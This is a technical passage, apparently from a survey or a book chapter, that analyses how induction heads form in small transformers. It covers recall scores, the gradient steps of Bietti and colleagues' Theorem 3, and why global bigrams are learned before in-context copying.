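Most research on induction heads uses a different kind of score. Olsson and colleagues score prefix matching by running the model on 25 random tokens repeated four times and averaging the attention that a head gives to the right positions in earlier repeats. This works on any transformer because it doesn't require knowing which vectors the matrices connect. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies a version of it to Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 1,024 attention heads. About 3% of the heads score 0.3 or higher, and the best reach 0.98.

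The prefix-matching score is poorly suited to studying learning order, because the second-layer head can find the right position only when the first-layer head has marked it. If the matching memory were perfect and the previous-token memory still random, the score would be close to chance, just as if both were random. The recall scores can distinguish these cases because they measure each matrix separately. Olsson and colleagues do have a separate previous-token score for the first-layer head, but no attention score can measure the matching step alone, because that step has no visible effect on attention until the marks are there.

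Olsson and colleagues also compute a measure from the weights that is closely related to the recall score. They score every token as the query against every token as the marked predecessor, put the scores in a table, and add up the diagonal. In the simplified network, the entries of this table are the association scores of the matching memory, and the diagonal contains exactly the intended pairs. The measure also weights each earlier head by how consistently it attends to the previous token, so it does not isolate the matching memory completely. Multiplying the whole matrix by ten would raise the toy table's diagonal sum from 1.43 to 14.3 but leave the recall score at 2/3. The sum also leaves out the wrong score of 0.60 that makes the lookup of "c" fail, which the recall score does reflect. In small attention-only models, they found that the diagonal sum correlated well with prefix matching.

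Even a near-perfect attention score does not prove that the model depends on the head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a top prefix-matching score between 0.87 and 0.98 in each of eight small language models; a random head would score about 0.01. Removing the top-scoring head reduced copying significantly in three models, but had a weak or non-significant effect in the GPT-2 family. The test compared each head with only 24 random ones, so it could not produce a p-value below 0.04 and may have missed small effects.

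Redundancy is another possible reason for the weak results. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, removing the strongest of eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by only about 1%, yet that head reached 98% accuracy with all the others switched off. A head can therefore do the job well and still make almost no difference when removed. The freezing experiment avoids this problem by using a single-head network, which is one reason to trust its results more than similar measurements in models with many heads.

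### Weak and rare pairs

The recall score depends only on the ranking of the outputs, so it counts even the narrowest win as a success. In the toy table, "b" succeeds with a score of 0.03. If these scores were the logits, the model would assign "b" a probability of 34%, barely above the 33% of a random guess. Yet "c" counts as a failure, although its score is more than sixteen times that of "b".

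A single gradient step can produce the same effect for a whole matrix. In the one-step example with a token and a random position as input, recall reaches 100% after the first step, while the loss falls only from 4.174 to 4.159. These figures assume 65 tokens, a step size of 1 and negligible overlaps.

Weak pairs matter even more in the key-query matrices because of the softmax. Suppose that at the last of 256 positions, the correct position has an attention score of 0.1 and all others have 0. The matrix ranks the correct position highest, but that position receives only 0.43% of the attention, compared with 0.39% under a uniform spread. For it to receive 90%, the gap between the scores has to be about 7.7. A rising recall curve therefore shows when a matrix begins to rank the correct positions highest, but the head may start to work noticeably later. Because this delay can differ between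 matrices, the order in which the recall curves rise may not match the order in which the parts become useful. Plotting the average gap between the correct score and the largest wrong one next to the recall score would show the delay.

The score also gives every intended pair the same weight, however rarely the network uses it. Bietti and colleagues plotted the association scores of their trained matrices as heat maps of inputs against outputs. The intended pairs stand out as a bright diagonal, which confirms that the matrices have roughly the predicted contents. But the matching memory stores capital-letter triggers more weakly than lower-case ones, probably because capitals are rare in the text and so are seldom chosen when triggers are sampled by frequency. A matrix that misses three rare capitals and one that misses "e", "t" and the space both have a recall score of 95%, but the second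 would damage the network's predictions far more.

For the previous-token memory, the average recall score can understate how often the circuit can already copy correctly. Bietti and colleagues found that this matrix learns positions before 64 much faster than later ones, which they attribute to most triggers first appearing early. A character that makes up 5% of the text first occurs around position 20 on average, and the second-layer head needs only one correctly marked occurrence to find the output token. If the matrix had stored all pairs for positions before 64 and no others, its recall score would be only about 25%, but the circuit could already copy in most cases. Separate scores for early and late positions, or for common and rare characters, would avoid this problem.

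A more basic limit is that someone has to specify the intended pairs before counting them. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If a network copied by some other method, all three recall scores could remain near chance while its accuracy rose. They would also fail to detect temporary solutions that disappear before training ends. Nanda and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task and required a lot of manual analysis. They add that such measures cannot yet predict when a sudden improvement will come.

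## The output memory and the first gradient step

In the freezing experiment, the output memory learned its pairs even though attention was still spread almost evenly over the sequence. A short calculation, the first part of Bietti and colleagues' Theorem 3, shows how. According to the theorem, three gradient steps can build the whole induction head if the first changes only the output memory $W_O^2$, the second only the matching memory $W_K^2$, and the third only the previous-token memory $W_K^1$.

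### The setting of the theorem

The derivation uses a simplified version of the trigger-output task. Each sequence has a single trigger. The trigger, its output token and the successor of every other token are drawn uniformly from the $N$ characters, so the network has no global bigrams to learn and needs no bigram memory. The sequence ends at position $T$, where the trigger occurs for the second time, and the loss covers only the prediction there. The right answer $y$ is therefore the token at position $t_o$, immediately after the trigger's first occurrence.

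The three trained matrices start at zero, and each takes one step along the population gradient. All other matrices keep their random initial values. The dimension has to be large enough for different embeddings to be treated as orthogonal, but the derivation gives no bound. For the later steps, Bietti and colleagues simplify the network further by building the second layer's keys only from the first layer's output, and its queries and values only from the original embeddings. In the third step they also replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation. They label the theorem informal.

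Theorem 3 shows that this order works but does not rule out others. When the weights start at zero, however, the output memory has to be learned first. While $W_O^2$ is zero, the second-layer head writes nothing to the residual stream, so changing where it attends cannot affect the loss, and both key-query gradients are zero.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove that attention-first training can fail even when the output weights don't start at zero. In their task, a single attention head and a linear output layer must detect whether a word contains one particular symbol. If attention starts out uniform and takes the first step, then for at least one choice of symbol, no later training of the output layer can bring the loss close to zero, whatever the initial output weights and step size. Training succeeds if the output layer takes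 one step, attention takes the next, and the output layer then trains to convergence.

### One extra copy of the answer

With both key-query matrices at zero, the second-layer head passes on the plain average of everything in the sequence. The output memory can learn from this average because it always includes the answer.

With $N = 65$ and $T = 256$, a given character, say "b", appears about 3.9 times in an average sequence. In sequences whose answer is "b", it appears about 4.9 times, because position $t_o$ always holds a "b", and every other character becomes slightly rarer. The answer can't be identified from the character counts of a single sequence, but averaged over many sequences with the answer "b", the counts differ from the overall average by about one extra "b".

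The gradient computes exactly this difference. The input to the output memory is

$$x = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_V^2 \big( w_E(z_t) + \varepsilon_t \big),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ contains the positional embedding and whatever the first layer has written at position $t$. Since $W_O^2$ is zero, the model gives every token a probability of $1/N$ (neglecting the small random logits that come directly from the residual stream). Each token is also the right answer with probability $1/N$. The general formula for a step with a summed input then becomes

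$$W_O^2 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k) \big( \mathbb{E}[x \mid y = k] - \mathbb{E}[x] \big)^\top .$$

Knowing the answer changes the distribution of only one token in the sequence, the one at $t_o$. Everything else has the same mean with and without the condition $y = k$, and cancels. Write $\bar w_E$ for the mean token embedding and $\Phi_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1$ for the first layer's random remapping. The result is

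$$W_O^2 = \frac{\eta}{NT} \sum_{k} w_U(k) \big( W_V^2 (w_E(k) - \bar w_E) \big)^\top + \frac{\eta \tau}{NT} \sum_{k} w_U(k) \big( W_V^2 \Phi_1 (w_E(k) - \bar w_E) \big)^\top .$$

The first sum is the desired memory, apart from the small correction $\bar w_E$. If overlaps between embeddings are negligible, a matching pair has an association score of about $\eta/(NT)$, which is $\eta / 16{,}640$ here. For a wrong pair, only the correction contributes, so the score is negative and about 65 times smaller in magnitude. The factor $1/N$ appears because each character is the answer in only one sequence out of 65, and the factor $1/T$ because the copy of the answer that is certain to be present is one of the 256 tokens in the average. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2024) repeat the derivation for a network that encodes relative instead of absolute positions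 and get the same scores, since uniform attention doesn't use positions.

Bietti and colleagues mention random initialisation in their informal statement of the theorem, but the calculation starts from zero. They expect the two initialisations to behave alike in high dimensions. But at 128 dimensions, a random $W_O^2$ gives every pair a score of about ±0.09, roughly 1,500 times what a step of size 1 adds. A single step would need a size of several thousand to stand out from this noise. Ordinary training instead takes many small steps in a similar direction.

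The uniform draws matter as well. In English text, "q" is nearly always followed by "u". If the output token is "q", the sequence contains an extra "q" and, most of the time, an extra "u" right after it. The same gradient step would then link "u" in the context to the prediction "q" almost as strongly as "q" itself. Most characters have a wider range of successors, so the problem should be much milder for them. The problem doesn't arise in the theorem's setting, because the token after the answer is independent of the answer.

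### Co-occurrence before attention

Snell, Zhong and colleagues described the same kind of learning two years earlier in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), as Bietti and colleagues acknowledge. They studied translation and text classification using a single attention head with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. Early in training, attention is uniform and the network learns which input words tend to occur with which output words. Attention later moves towards the input words that the network already links to the correct output.

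To test the first stage, they trained networks with attention weights held uniform and measured how strongly each input word on its own predicted the correct output. They then compared these measurements with the attention of a normally trained network. On an English–German translation dataset, the word that received the most attention was among the top 5% of predictors in 31% of cases, against 7% for a random baseline. On film reviews, the figures were 53% and 5%. The word links evidently do not depend on learned attention, although the agreement is far from complete.

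A second experiment removed the co-occurrence signal. The task was to copy the input, but every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, so each input word occurred with every output word equally often. Over 20 random seeds, the network sometimes failed to learn this task. When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, the network succeeded every time. The trigger-output task would have the same problem if every sequence contained each character equally often. The average token embedding would then be identical for all answers, and the first sum in $W_O^2$ would vanish.

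### Unwanted associations through the first layer

The second sum in $W_O^2$ links each output to a remapped version of the same token. It arises because the untrained first-layer head also attends uniformly. At position $t$, it writes the remapped average of all tokens so far. Once "b" has appeared at position $t_o$, every later position $t$ therefore contains a faint copy of it with weight $1/t$. The expected total weight of these copies is

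$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t = t_o}^{T} \frac{1}{t} \right].$$

Under the uniform assumptions, $t_o$ is equally likely to be any position from 2 to $T$, which gives $\tau \approx 0.98$ for $T = 256$, so the unwanted associations are almost exactly as strong as the intended ones.

The associations from remapped tokens do little harm while attention is uniform because, like those from ordinary tokens, they map a token in the context to that same token as the prediction. They become a problem once the circuit is complete. In "a b … a", the finished first-layer head adds a remapped "a" at the position of "b", and the second-layer head reads both. With $W_O^2$ as it stands after one gradient step, the correct prediction "b" would score $\eta/(NT)$ and the trigger "a" would score $0.98\,\eta/(NT)$. At 128 dimensions, random overlaps between embeddings would often give "a" the higher score.

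Bietti and colleagues suggest that training may remove these associations once attention focuses on the right tokens. The gradient formula supports this, because when a network predicts "a" too often on inputs that contain a remapped "a", the gradient step weakens that association. But this correction requires further steps on $W_O^2$, and the theorem covers only one pass through the three matrices.

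### A correct memory with near-random predictions

After the first step, the output memory ranks the right output highest for every character, but the network still predicts almost at random, partly because the scores are so small. With a step size of 1, the intended associations raise a character's logit by about 0.0000002 for each extra copy in the context.

A larger step would not solve the problem, because the average contains too little information about the answer. A character that is neither the trigger nor the answer appears about four times per sequence, with a standard deviation of about two. The answer appears one more time on average, which is well within this variation, and the most common of the other characters typically appears about nine times. The trigger appears exactly twice, which makes it stand out slightly, but it is independent of the answer.

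Averaging over many sequences makes the right pairs stand out in the gradient, but each prediction is based on only one sequence. To use the memory, the network therefore needs attention weights concentrated on position $t_o$. The predictions remain close to $1/N$, so the calculation for the second step can use this value again.

### One-step recall with limited data

The population gradient assumes unlimited data, so Bietti and colleagues also estimated the difference of means from finite samples. The data came from the fuller version of the task, with Shakespeare's character statistics, five random triggers and uniform output tokens. For each answer $k$, they computed the average input $\mu_k$ before that answer, subtracted the overall average $\mu$, and checked which character the difference most resembled:

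$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ k = \arg\max_{k'} \big( W_V^2 w_E(k') \big)^\top (\mu_k - \mu) \Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Each batch contained 32 sequences of 256 characters, or 8,192 tokens. A few batches, or tens of thousands of tokens, were enough to extract a useful signal, and accuracy rose with both the dimension and the number of batches.

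The theorem's setting would need considerably more data, because the noise in a character's count there is about twice the signal of one extra copy. Averaging over 50 sequences per answer reduces the noise to about 0.28 copies. The largest of 64 such errors is then about 0.65 copies, so most answers should be correct. Fifty sequences for each of 65 answers make about 830,000 tokens. The experiment has a stronger signal because an output token follows its trigger every time. A trigger that makes up 5% of the text occurs about 13 times in 256 characters, so it adds about 13 copies of its output token.

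The measure is also an easier test than a full gradient step would be. Its inputs contain only token embeddings, without the first layer's contribution, so it cannot detect the unwanted associations. It also uses the best input for each output, so random overlaps between output embeddings don't affect it. The freezing experiment avoids both limitations because it trained $W_O^2$ inside the whole network and measured recall from input to output, and the matrix still learned the right pairs.

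Longer training of $W_O^2$ alone is also faster at higher dimension. Bietti and colleagues suspect that a higher dimension makes this convex problem better conditioned, meaning that gradient descent progresses at a more even rate in all directions. But part of the difference in speed comes from tuning. The small networks fell further behind when every dimension used the same learning rate, probably because the standard scaling of the initial weights suits some dimensions better than others.

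Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, work out the trade-off between data and dimension for a one-layer network. In their task, a special vector marks one token in a random sequence, much as a finished previous-token head would mark it, and the network must output that token's fixed partner. Training starts from zero and takes one step on the value matrix (which here does the job of the output memory), one on the key-query matrix and another on the value matrix. For $n$ training sequences, one of the conditions for success is, up to logarithmic factors,

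$$n\, d\, \min(d, T) \gtrsim N\, T^{3/2} .$$

Longer sequences therefore require more data, a higher dimension, or both. As long as $d$ is below $T$, doubling $d$ cuts the data required by this condition to a quarter. The noise behind the condition arises in the second step, when the key-query matrix has to pick out the marked token using the value matrix from the first step.

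## The key-query matching memory and the second gradient step

After the first step, the output memory turns any attended token into a prediction of that token, but the second-layer head still averages over all 256 positions. The second step of Theorem 3 trains the matching memory $W_K^2$, which has to direct attention from the second "a" in "a b … a" to the position of "b". Although the first-layer head is still untrained and doesn't clearly mark each position with the token before it, the step works because a plain average over the preceding tokens includes a small contribution from the trigger "a".

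### The gradient at uniform attention

Lemma 4 of Bietti and colleagues gives the gradient for $W = W_K^2$ at $W = 0$. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the inputs to the second layer, $\bar x$ their mean, and $\Phi_2 = W_O^2 W_V^2$. The attention score of position $t$ is $x_t^\top W x_T$, with the key on the left and the query on the right. (The lemma's $W$ is the transpose of the matching memory given earlier, which is only a change of notation.)

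When all scores are zero, every position has weight $1/T$. Raising one score by a small amount $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon/T$ to the weight of that position and takes $\epsilon/T^2$ from every position, so the total stays at one. Combining this with the derivative of the cross-entropy loss gives

$$\nabla_W L \big|_{W=0} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[ \big(\hat p(k \mid X) - \mathbb{1}\{y = k\}\big)\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( w_U(k)^\top \Phi_2 x_t \big)\, (x_t - \bar x)\, x_T^\top \right].$$

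The first factor is the prediction error for token $k$. The second, $w_U(k)^\top \Phi_2 x_t$, is how much full attention to position $t$ would raise the logit of $k$. The rest is the outer product of a key, minus the average key, and the current query. A descent step therefore strengthens the link between a key and the query when attending to that key's position favors the correct token more than attending to an average position does.

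### Why the output memory has to come first

The second factor depends entirely on the output memory. If $W_O^2$ is zero, the whole gradient is zero. If $W_O^2$ is random, the factor is about ±0.09 at 128 dimensions, whether or not the attended token is the answer.

Some of this noise could still point in a useful direction, but the effect is typically small. In the theorem's setting, the answer is equally likely to be any of the 65 characters, so the strength of the correct match depends on the average score of the 65 correct output pairs. For a random matrix, this average has a standard deviation of $0.09/\sqrt{65} \approx 0.011$, about a ninetieth of the average in a memory that stores every pair with weight one. The random matrix's average is also as likely to be negative as positive, and a negative average would push attention away from the right position. This fits the freezing experiment,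 in which the key-query matrices learned nothing while the output memory stayed random.

Snell and colleagues found the same dependence in their LSTM networks. They measured how much probability the network would give the correct output if it attended to only one input word, which is close to what the second factor measures here. When they froze this word-level knowledge in a text classifier, the attention failed to learn.

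Once the output memory has taken its step, the factor becomes informative. Write $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$ for the score that the first step gives a correct pair. Then

$$w_U(k)^\top \Phi_2 x_t \approx \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\{z_t = k\}.$$

The predictions are still close to $1/N$ for every token. They contribute the same amount, $\alpha/N$, at every position, and since the deviations $x_t - \bar x$ add up to zero, this part cancels. One step of size $\eta$ from zero leaves

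$$W_K^2 \approx \frac{\eta \alpha}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{t:\, z_t = y} (x_t - \bar x)\, x_T^\top \Big].$$

Only positions that hold the answer token contribute to the gradient step. The output memory has in effect determined which positions the model should attend to, and the step links the keys at those positions to the current query.

### A trace of the trigger in a uniform average

To see what those keys contain, Bietti and colleagues simplify the network. The second layer's queries and values see only the original embeddings, $x_{t,0} = w_E(z_t) + p_t$, and its keys see only what the first layer has written. The untrained first-layer head attends uniformly, so it writes

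$$x_{t,1} = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{s=1}^{t} \Phi_1 \big( w_E(z_s) + p_s \big), \qquad \Phi_1 = W_O^1 W_V^1 .$$

Suppose the trigger "a" first appears at position 19 and its output token "b" at position 20. The key at position 20 then contains the remapped "a" with weight 1/20, or 0.05. This weight is zero before position 19 and falls as $1/t$ from there on, so it averages about 0.01 over all 256 positions. The key at "b" contains "a" about five times as strongly as an average key, and the gradient step links this excess to the query "a". Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, rely on the same weak signal in a model with only three trainable parameters.

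Position 20 is distinguished only because the output memory matches the token there to the answer. The keys alone would not distinguish it, since the trigger's own position has a slightly higher weight, 1/19, and position 21 has 1/21.

For a general position $t_o$ of the output token, let $m(t_o)$ be the trigger's weight averaged over all keys. The excess is then

$$\gamma_T = \mathbb{E}\big[\, 1/t_o - m(t_o) \,\big], \qquad m(t_o) = \frac{1}{T} \Big( \frac{1}{T} + \sum_{r \ge t_o - 1}^{T} 1/r \Big).$$

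The separate $1/T$ inside the brackets accounts for the trigger's second occurrence, at position $T$. Bietti and colleagues expect $t_o$ to lie near $T/2$ and conclude that $\gamma_T$ is at least a constant times $1/T$. If $t_o$ were exactly $T/2$, $\gamma_T$ would be about $1.3/T$. But in their uniform setting $t_o$ is spread evenly over the sequence, and early triggers contribute much more, which raises $\gamma_T$ to about $4/T$ for $T = 256$. The excess is positive wherever the output token appears, so the argument does not depend on the token's typical position.

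### Output, trigger and remaining positions

To show that the second gradient step stores the pair ("a" as predecessor, "a" as current token) more strongly than any mismatched pair, Bietti and colleagues split the sum over positions into three groups and bound each one.

- The output position $t_o$ always holds the answer. It gives the correct pair a contribution of at least order $1/T$, and a mismatched pair one of at most order $1/N$.
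- The two trigger positions, $t_o - 1$ and $T$, hold the trigger. They matter only when the trigger is its own output token, which happens for one answer in $N$, so their contribution is at most of order $1/N$.
- Each remaining position may hold another copy of the answer by accident, with probability $1/(N-1)$. There are nearly $T$ such positions and the keys have bounded length, so the total is at most of order $T/N$.

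Write $S_{ij}$ for the association score that the step gives to the remapped token $i$ as the key and the token $j$ as the query. Together, the three bounds give

$$S_{ij} \approx \frac{\eta\alpha}{NT}\, \big( G_{ij} + E_{ij} \big).$$

The wanted term $G_{ij}$ is at least of order $1/T$ for a correct pair ($i = j$) and zero otherwise. The error $E_{ij}$ is at most of order $T/N$. The prefactor $1/N$ is the probability that $j$ is the trigger.

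The positional embeddings also leave a residue. Keys contain averages of them, so the gradient step can store a preference for certain positions that is the same for every trigger. Wang and Sato's version avoids this residue by using relative positions, which keep positional information out of the averages, but they get the same two orders, $1/T$ and $T/N$.

### Does the error bound hold up?

As written, the formula does not establish the match at the size of the experiments. The wanted term exceeds the largest permitted error only if $1/T$ is well above $T/N$, so $N$ must be much greater than $T^2$. At $T = 256$, the vocabulary would have to be far larger than 65,536. With a vocabulary of 65 characters, the sequences would have to be much shorter than eight characters. At $N = 65$ and $T = 256$, the permitted error is about 1,000 times the wanted term, $1/T$.

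Bietti and colleagues say that the bound on the remaining positions is crude and that one could control this term "much more finely", because the tokens there have similar distributions whatever the answer is. They don't do the calculation, but it is short for the uniform setting.

The quantity $T/N \approx 3.9$ is roughly the expected number of accidental copies of the answer. These copies fall at random positions unrelated to the trigger, so the keys there contain the trigger about as strongly as an average key does, and almost nothing remains after subtracting $\bar x$. The crude bound instead treats their contributions as all large and pointing in the same direction. The table shows the contributions to the correct pair inside the brackets of the formula. It omits constants in the bounds and sequences in which the trigger is its own output token.

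| Positions | Bound in the derivation | Bound at $N=65$, $T=256$ | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | at least order $1/T$ | 0.004 | 0.0162 |
| Trigger | at most order $1/N$ | 0.015 | 0 |
| Remaining | at most order $T/N$ | 3.9 | −0.0006 |

The remaining positions therefore reduce the wanted term by about 4%.

The scores of the mismatched pairs follow from a symmetry. Every first-layer output is an average, so the weights of its 65 characters add up to one, and the weights in $x_{t,1} - \bar x_1$ add up to zero. The other 64 characters must therefore lose, in total, the weight that the trigger gains. In the uniform setting they are interchangeable, so each loses $0.0156/64 \approx 0.0002$. For exactly orthogonal embeddings, the correct pair then has the highest score for every trigger, even if $N$ does not exceed $T^2$ or $T$. The derivation's conclusion is sound, and its only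 flaw is that the published bound is too weak to support it.

This repair still assumes unlimited data, uniform characters and negligible overlaps. As with the output memory, the noise of a random initial matrix would hide the effect of a single small step. With a step size of 1 in both steps, the correct pair's score is only about $6 \times 10^{-11}$.

### What the experiments add

The freezing experiment tests the central claim under conditions the theorem does not cover: five triggers, uneven character frequencies and random initial matrices. When the previous-token memory was frozen, the first layer attended almost uniformly, as in the derivation, and the matching memory still learned its pairs.

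The experiment also dropped the restriction on keys, queries and values. In the full residual stream, each key contains the token at its own position as well as the first layer's average, so the gradient can also link the query to tokens at the attended position. The values also contain first-layer output, which activates the unwanted associations in the output memory. Later positions, which contain faint copies of "b", would then also support the answer "b". The derivation avoids these terms by cutting the paths that carry them. The matrix learned the right pairs with all paths open, so the extra terms evidently do not prevent the match, although the experiment doesn't measure their size.

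The formula also helps explain which pairs are slow to form. If some characters serve as triggers more often than others, the factor $1/N$ becomes the probability that $j$ is the trigger, so rare triggers get smaller updates. Rare triggers also tend to appear later in a sequence, where they contribute less to the first-layer average. Both effects would weaken the entries for capital letters in the trained matching memory. A few fixed triggers should be easier to store than random ones, because random triggers spread the updates over the whole alphabet. Bietti and colleagues found that in-context learning was slower with random triggers and, based on the recall scores, they attribute the delay mainly to the key-query matrices.

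### Attention after the second step

Even when the matching memory ranks every pair correctly, the head can still attend to the wrong position. Bietti and colleagues note that a large enough step would sharpen the softmax and concentrate attention on the stored associations. But while the first layer still averages uniformly, those associations give the wrong token the highest score. In the example above, the attention score is proportional to the weight of "a" in each key, and that weight is highest at position 19, the position of "a" itself.

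Suppose the matching memory has grown until its correct pairs have a score of 100. The position of "a" (19) then receives about 11% of the attention and the position of "b" (20) about 9%, with most of the rest spread over later positions. The output memory turns this mixture into a prediction of "a". Scaling the matching memory up further makes the error worse, because it enlarges the small advantage of position 19 over position 20. For position 20 to receive more attention than position 19, the first-layer head has to stop averaging and copy only the previous token, so that the position of "b" is marked with "a".

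## Why global bigrams are learned before in-context copying

The third gradient step of Theorem 3 makes this change. With the output and matching memories in place, and for a large enough vocabulary, the step links each position to the previous one more strongly than to any other, so the first-layer head begins to mark the position of "b" with "a". But the theorem covers training one matrix at a time and leaves out the bigram memory $W_F$. In ordinary training, all four matrices change together and the loss covers every position. The network can then lower the loss by learning global bigrams or by learning to copy, and it learns the bigrams first.

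### Training all four matrices together

Bietti and colleagues trained their simplified network in this way and tracked two parts of the loss. The global loss is the average over positions where the current character is not a trigger. The in-context loss is the average over the second and later occurrences of each trigger.

The global loss fell steeply in the early iterations, and so did the KL divergence between the bigram memory's predictions and the true bigram table. The output memory's recall score also rose early, but this did little for copying, as in the freezing experiment. The in-context loss fell only slightly at first and mostly later, a delay that Bietti and colleagues attribute to the key-query matrices.

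The network learns global bigrams before copying because it learns them faster, not because copying depends on them. In the freezing experiment, the network still learned to copy with no bigram memory and no loss on global positions. The key-query matrices, by contrast, come after the output memory because they cannot learn without it. Knowing the bigrams may still make copying easier to learn. Once the bigram memory is accurate, the errors at non-trigger positions average out to nearly zero, and the remaining gradient comes mainly from the triggers. Bietti and colleagues use this argument to justify dropping $W_F$ from their theorem.

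### What makes the bigrams faster

The bigram memory reads the residual stream at the current position, which contains the current character's embedding at full strength. That embedding is the only input required to predict a global bigram. The output memory initially receives an average over the 200-character sequence, so each character has a weight of only 1/200.

Most positions also provide a training example for the bigram memory. If there are three triggers and each makes up 5% of the text, about 218 of the 256 positions follow the global statistics. About 35 test copying, since the first occurrence of each trigger doesn't count.

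A rough calculation shows how much these two differences matter. If a character makes up 5% of the text and has a particular successor 30% of the time, then by Lemma 1 a first gradient step of size 1 raises the bigram memory's score for this pair by $0.05 \times (0.3 - 1/65) \approx 0.014$. About 14% of positions test copying, and a given character is the answer at one in 65 of these. At those positions, it makes up about 5 percentage points more of the average than usual. The step therefore raises the output memory's score for that character by about $0.14 \times \tfrac{1}{65} \times 0.05 \approx 0.0001$, less than a hundredth as much. The effect on predictions is even smaller, because the output memory applies this score to an average in which the answer has a weight of roughly 5%. The recall score can therefore rise long before the in-context loss falls.

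The key-query matrices start even more slowly because each gradient contains the scores of the matrices learned before it. With a step size of 1 in the theorem's setting, the score of a correct pair is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ in the output memory and $6 \times 10^{-11}$ in the matching memory. The delay is shorter in a real run, where the earlier matrices keep growing and enlarge the later gradients. Copying still requires several matrices to be learned in turn, while the bigram memory can start forming immediately.

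Convexity also makes the bigrams easier to learn. The loss is convex when only $W_F$ or only the output memory changes, which helps explain why both matrices improve early. The loss is not convex when all the circuit's matrices change together, because they multiply one another and two of them act through a softmax.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified attention model learns factual recall in a similar order. During training, the model passes through a stage in which its answer depends on the relation but not on the subject. Given a prompt for the capital of France, it would spread its prediction over capitals in general. As with bigrams, the model learns to predict from one input before it learns to combine several.

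### Noise in the gradient

These calculations use exact averages over the data, but real training estimates each gradient from a batch. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) argue in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that the noise in this estimate affects attention much more than the feed-forward block.

In a modified version of the trigger-output task, a single trigger is followed with probability $1-\alpha$ by the sequence's own output token, and with probability $\alpha$ by a generic token that is the same in every sequence. The generic token corresponds to "the" after "John gave a book to", where global statistics favour "the" but a name mentioned earlier, such as "Mary", may be the better continuation.

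For the theorem, they reduce the network to one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix, and supply the previous token at every position. All trained matrices start at zero and take one gradient step on $m$ random sequences, each of which ends with the trigger. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the generic token minus the largest other logit, computed separately for the two parts of the network. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and writing $\ell = \ln(2(N+1)/\delta)$,

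$$|\Delta_{\text{ff}} - \eta_f\, \alpha| \le \eta_f\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{m}}\right), \qquad \left|\Delta_{\text{attn}} - \frac{\eta_v\, \hat\alpha}{N}\right| \le \eta_v\, O\!\left(\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{TN} + \frac{1}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\ell}{m}} + \frac{\ell}{m}\right).$$

Here $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the two learning rates, and $\hat\alpha$ is close to $\alpha$ when the generic token is rare in the context. In the feed-forward part, the signal is $\alpha$ and exceeds the error once $m$ is a moderate multiple of $\ell$, which barely grows with the vocabulary. In the attention part, the signal is smaller by a factor of $N$, and the last error term falls below it only when $m$ is at least of order $N$, up to the logarithmic factor.

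The factor $N$ comes from how much the inputs vary between sequences. Every sequence ends with the trigger, so the feed-forward matrix always receives the same token embedding for the current position. The value matrix receives an average of random character embeddings, and the averages from two sequences have a dot product of only about $1/N$. Most of what it learns from one sequence is therefore useless for the next.

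The theorem compares two places to store the same global association. It explains why the generic token ends up in the feed-forward block, but not how long copying takes to learn. With $N = 65$ characters, the difference in required data is modest, since a single batch has 512 sequences, about eight times $N$. The difference should matter much more for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Ending every sequence with the same trigger also makes the feed-forward matrix easier to learn, because a full bigram table would require examples of every character.

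A second theorem covers attention and assumes unlimited data. Once the feed-forward matrix has learned the generic token, one step on the key-query matrix makes attention higher at positions just after a trigger than elsewhere, by a margin of at least order $N^{-3}$. Among these positions, attention is higher on the sequence's own output token than on the generic one, by a margin of at least order $N^{-4}$. At $N = 65$, these powers are about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the proof predicts the right direction but a very weak first step.

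A full two-layer network trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ learned in the same order. It predicted the generic token with high probability after very few steps, and its induction head formed more slowly. After training, the network gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, as the data require. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward block, the probability of the sequence's own output token rose to about 0.98. The second-layer head attended to the position after a trigger if it held this output token, but not if it held the generic one. A network trained without the generic token attended to every token that followed a trigger, and became more selective when they fine-tuned it on the noisy data.

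Chen and colleagues then looked for the same division of labour in Pythia-1B, an open language model with saved checkpoints from its training. They gave it 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Between steps 10 and 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". The probability of the correct name began to rise after about step 500, and after step 2,000 it was higher than that of either "the" or the other name.

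They also truncated feed-forward weights in the trained model with LASER, which replaces a matrix with a low-rank approximation. At step 14,000, this raised the ratio of the correct name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", truncation lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.08 to 0.30.

The truncation results are good evidence that feed-forward weights promote generic words in these prompts. The timing is weaker evidence about bigrams, because a model at step 10 may only have learned that "the" is a very common word. Choosing the right name also requires a larger circuit than an induction head. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, truncation helped when the prompt contained only one or two worked examples. With one example, it raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1%.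 With the standard eight examples, truncation slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models tested, so the feed-forward weights evidently contain useful information too.

### The same order without a feed-forward block

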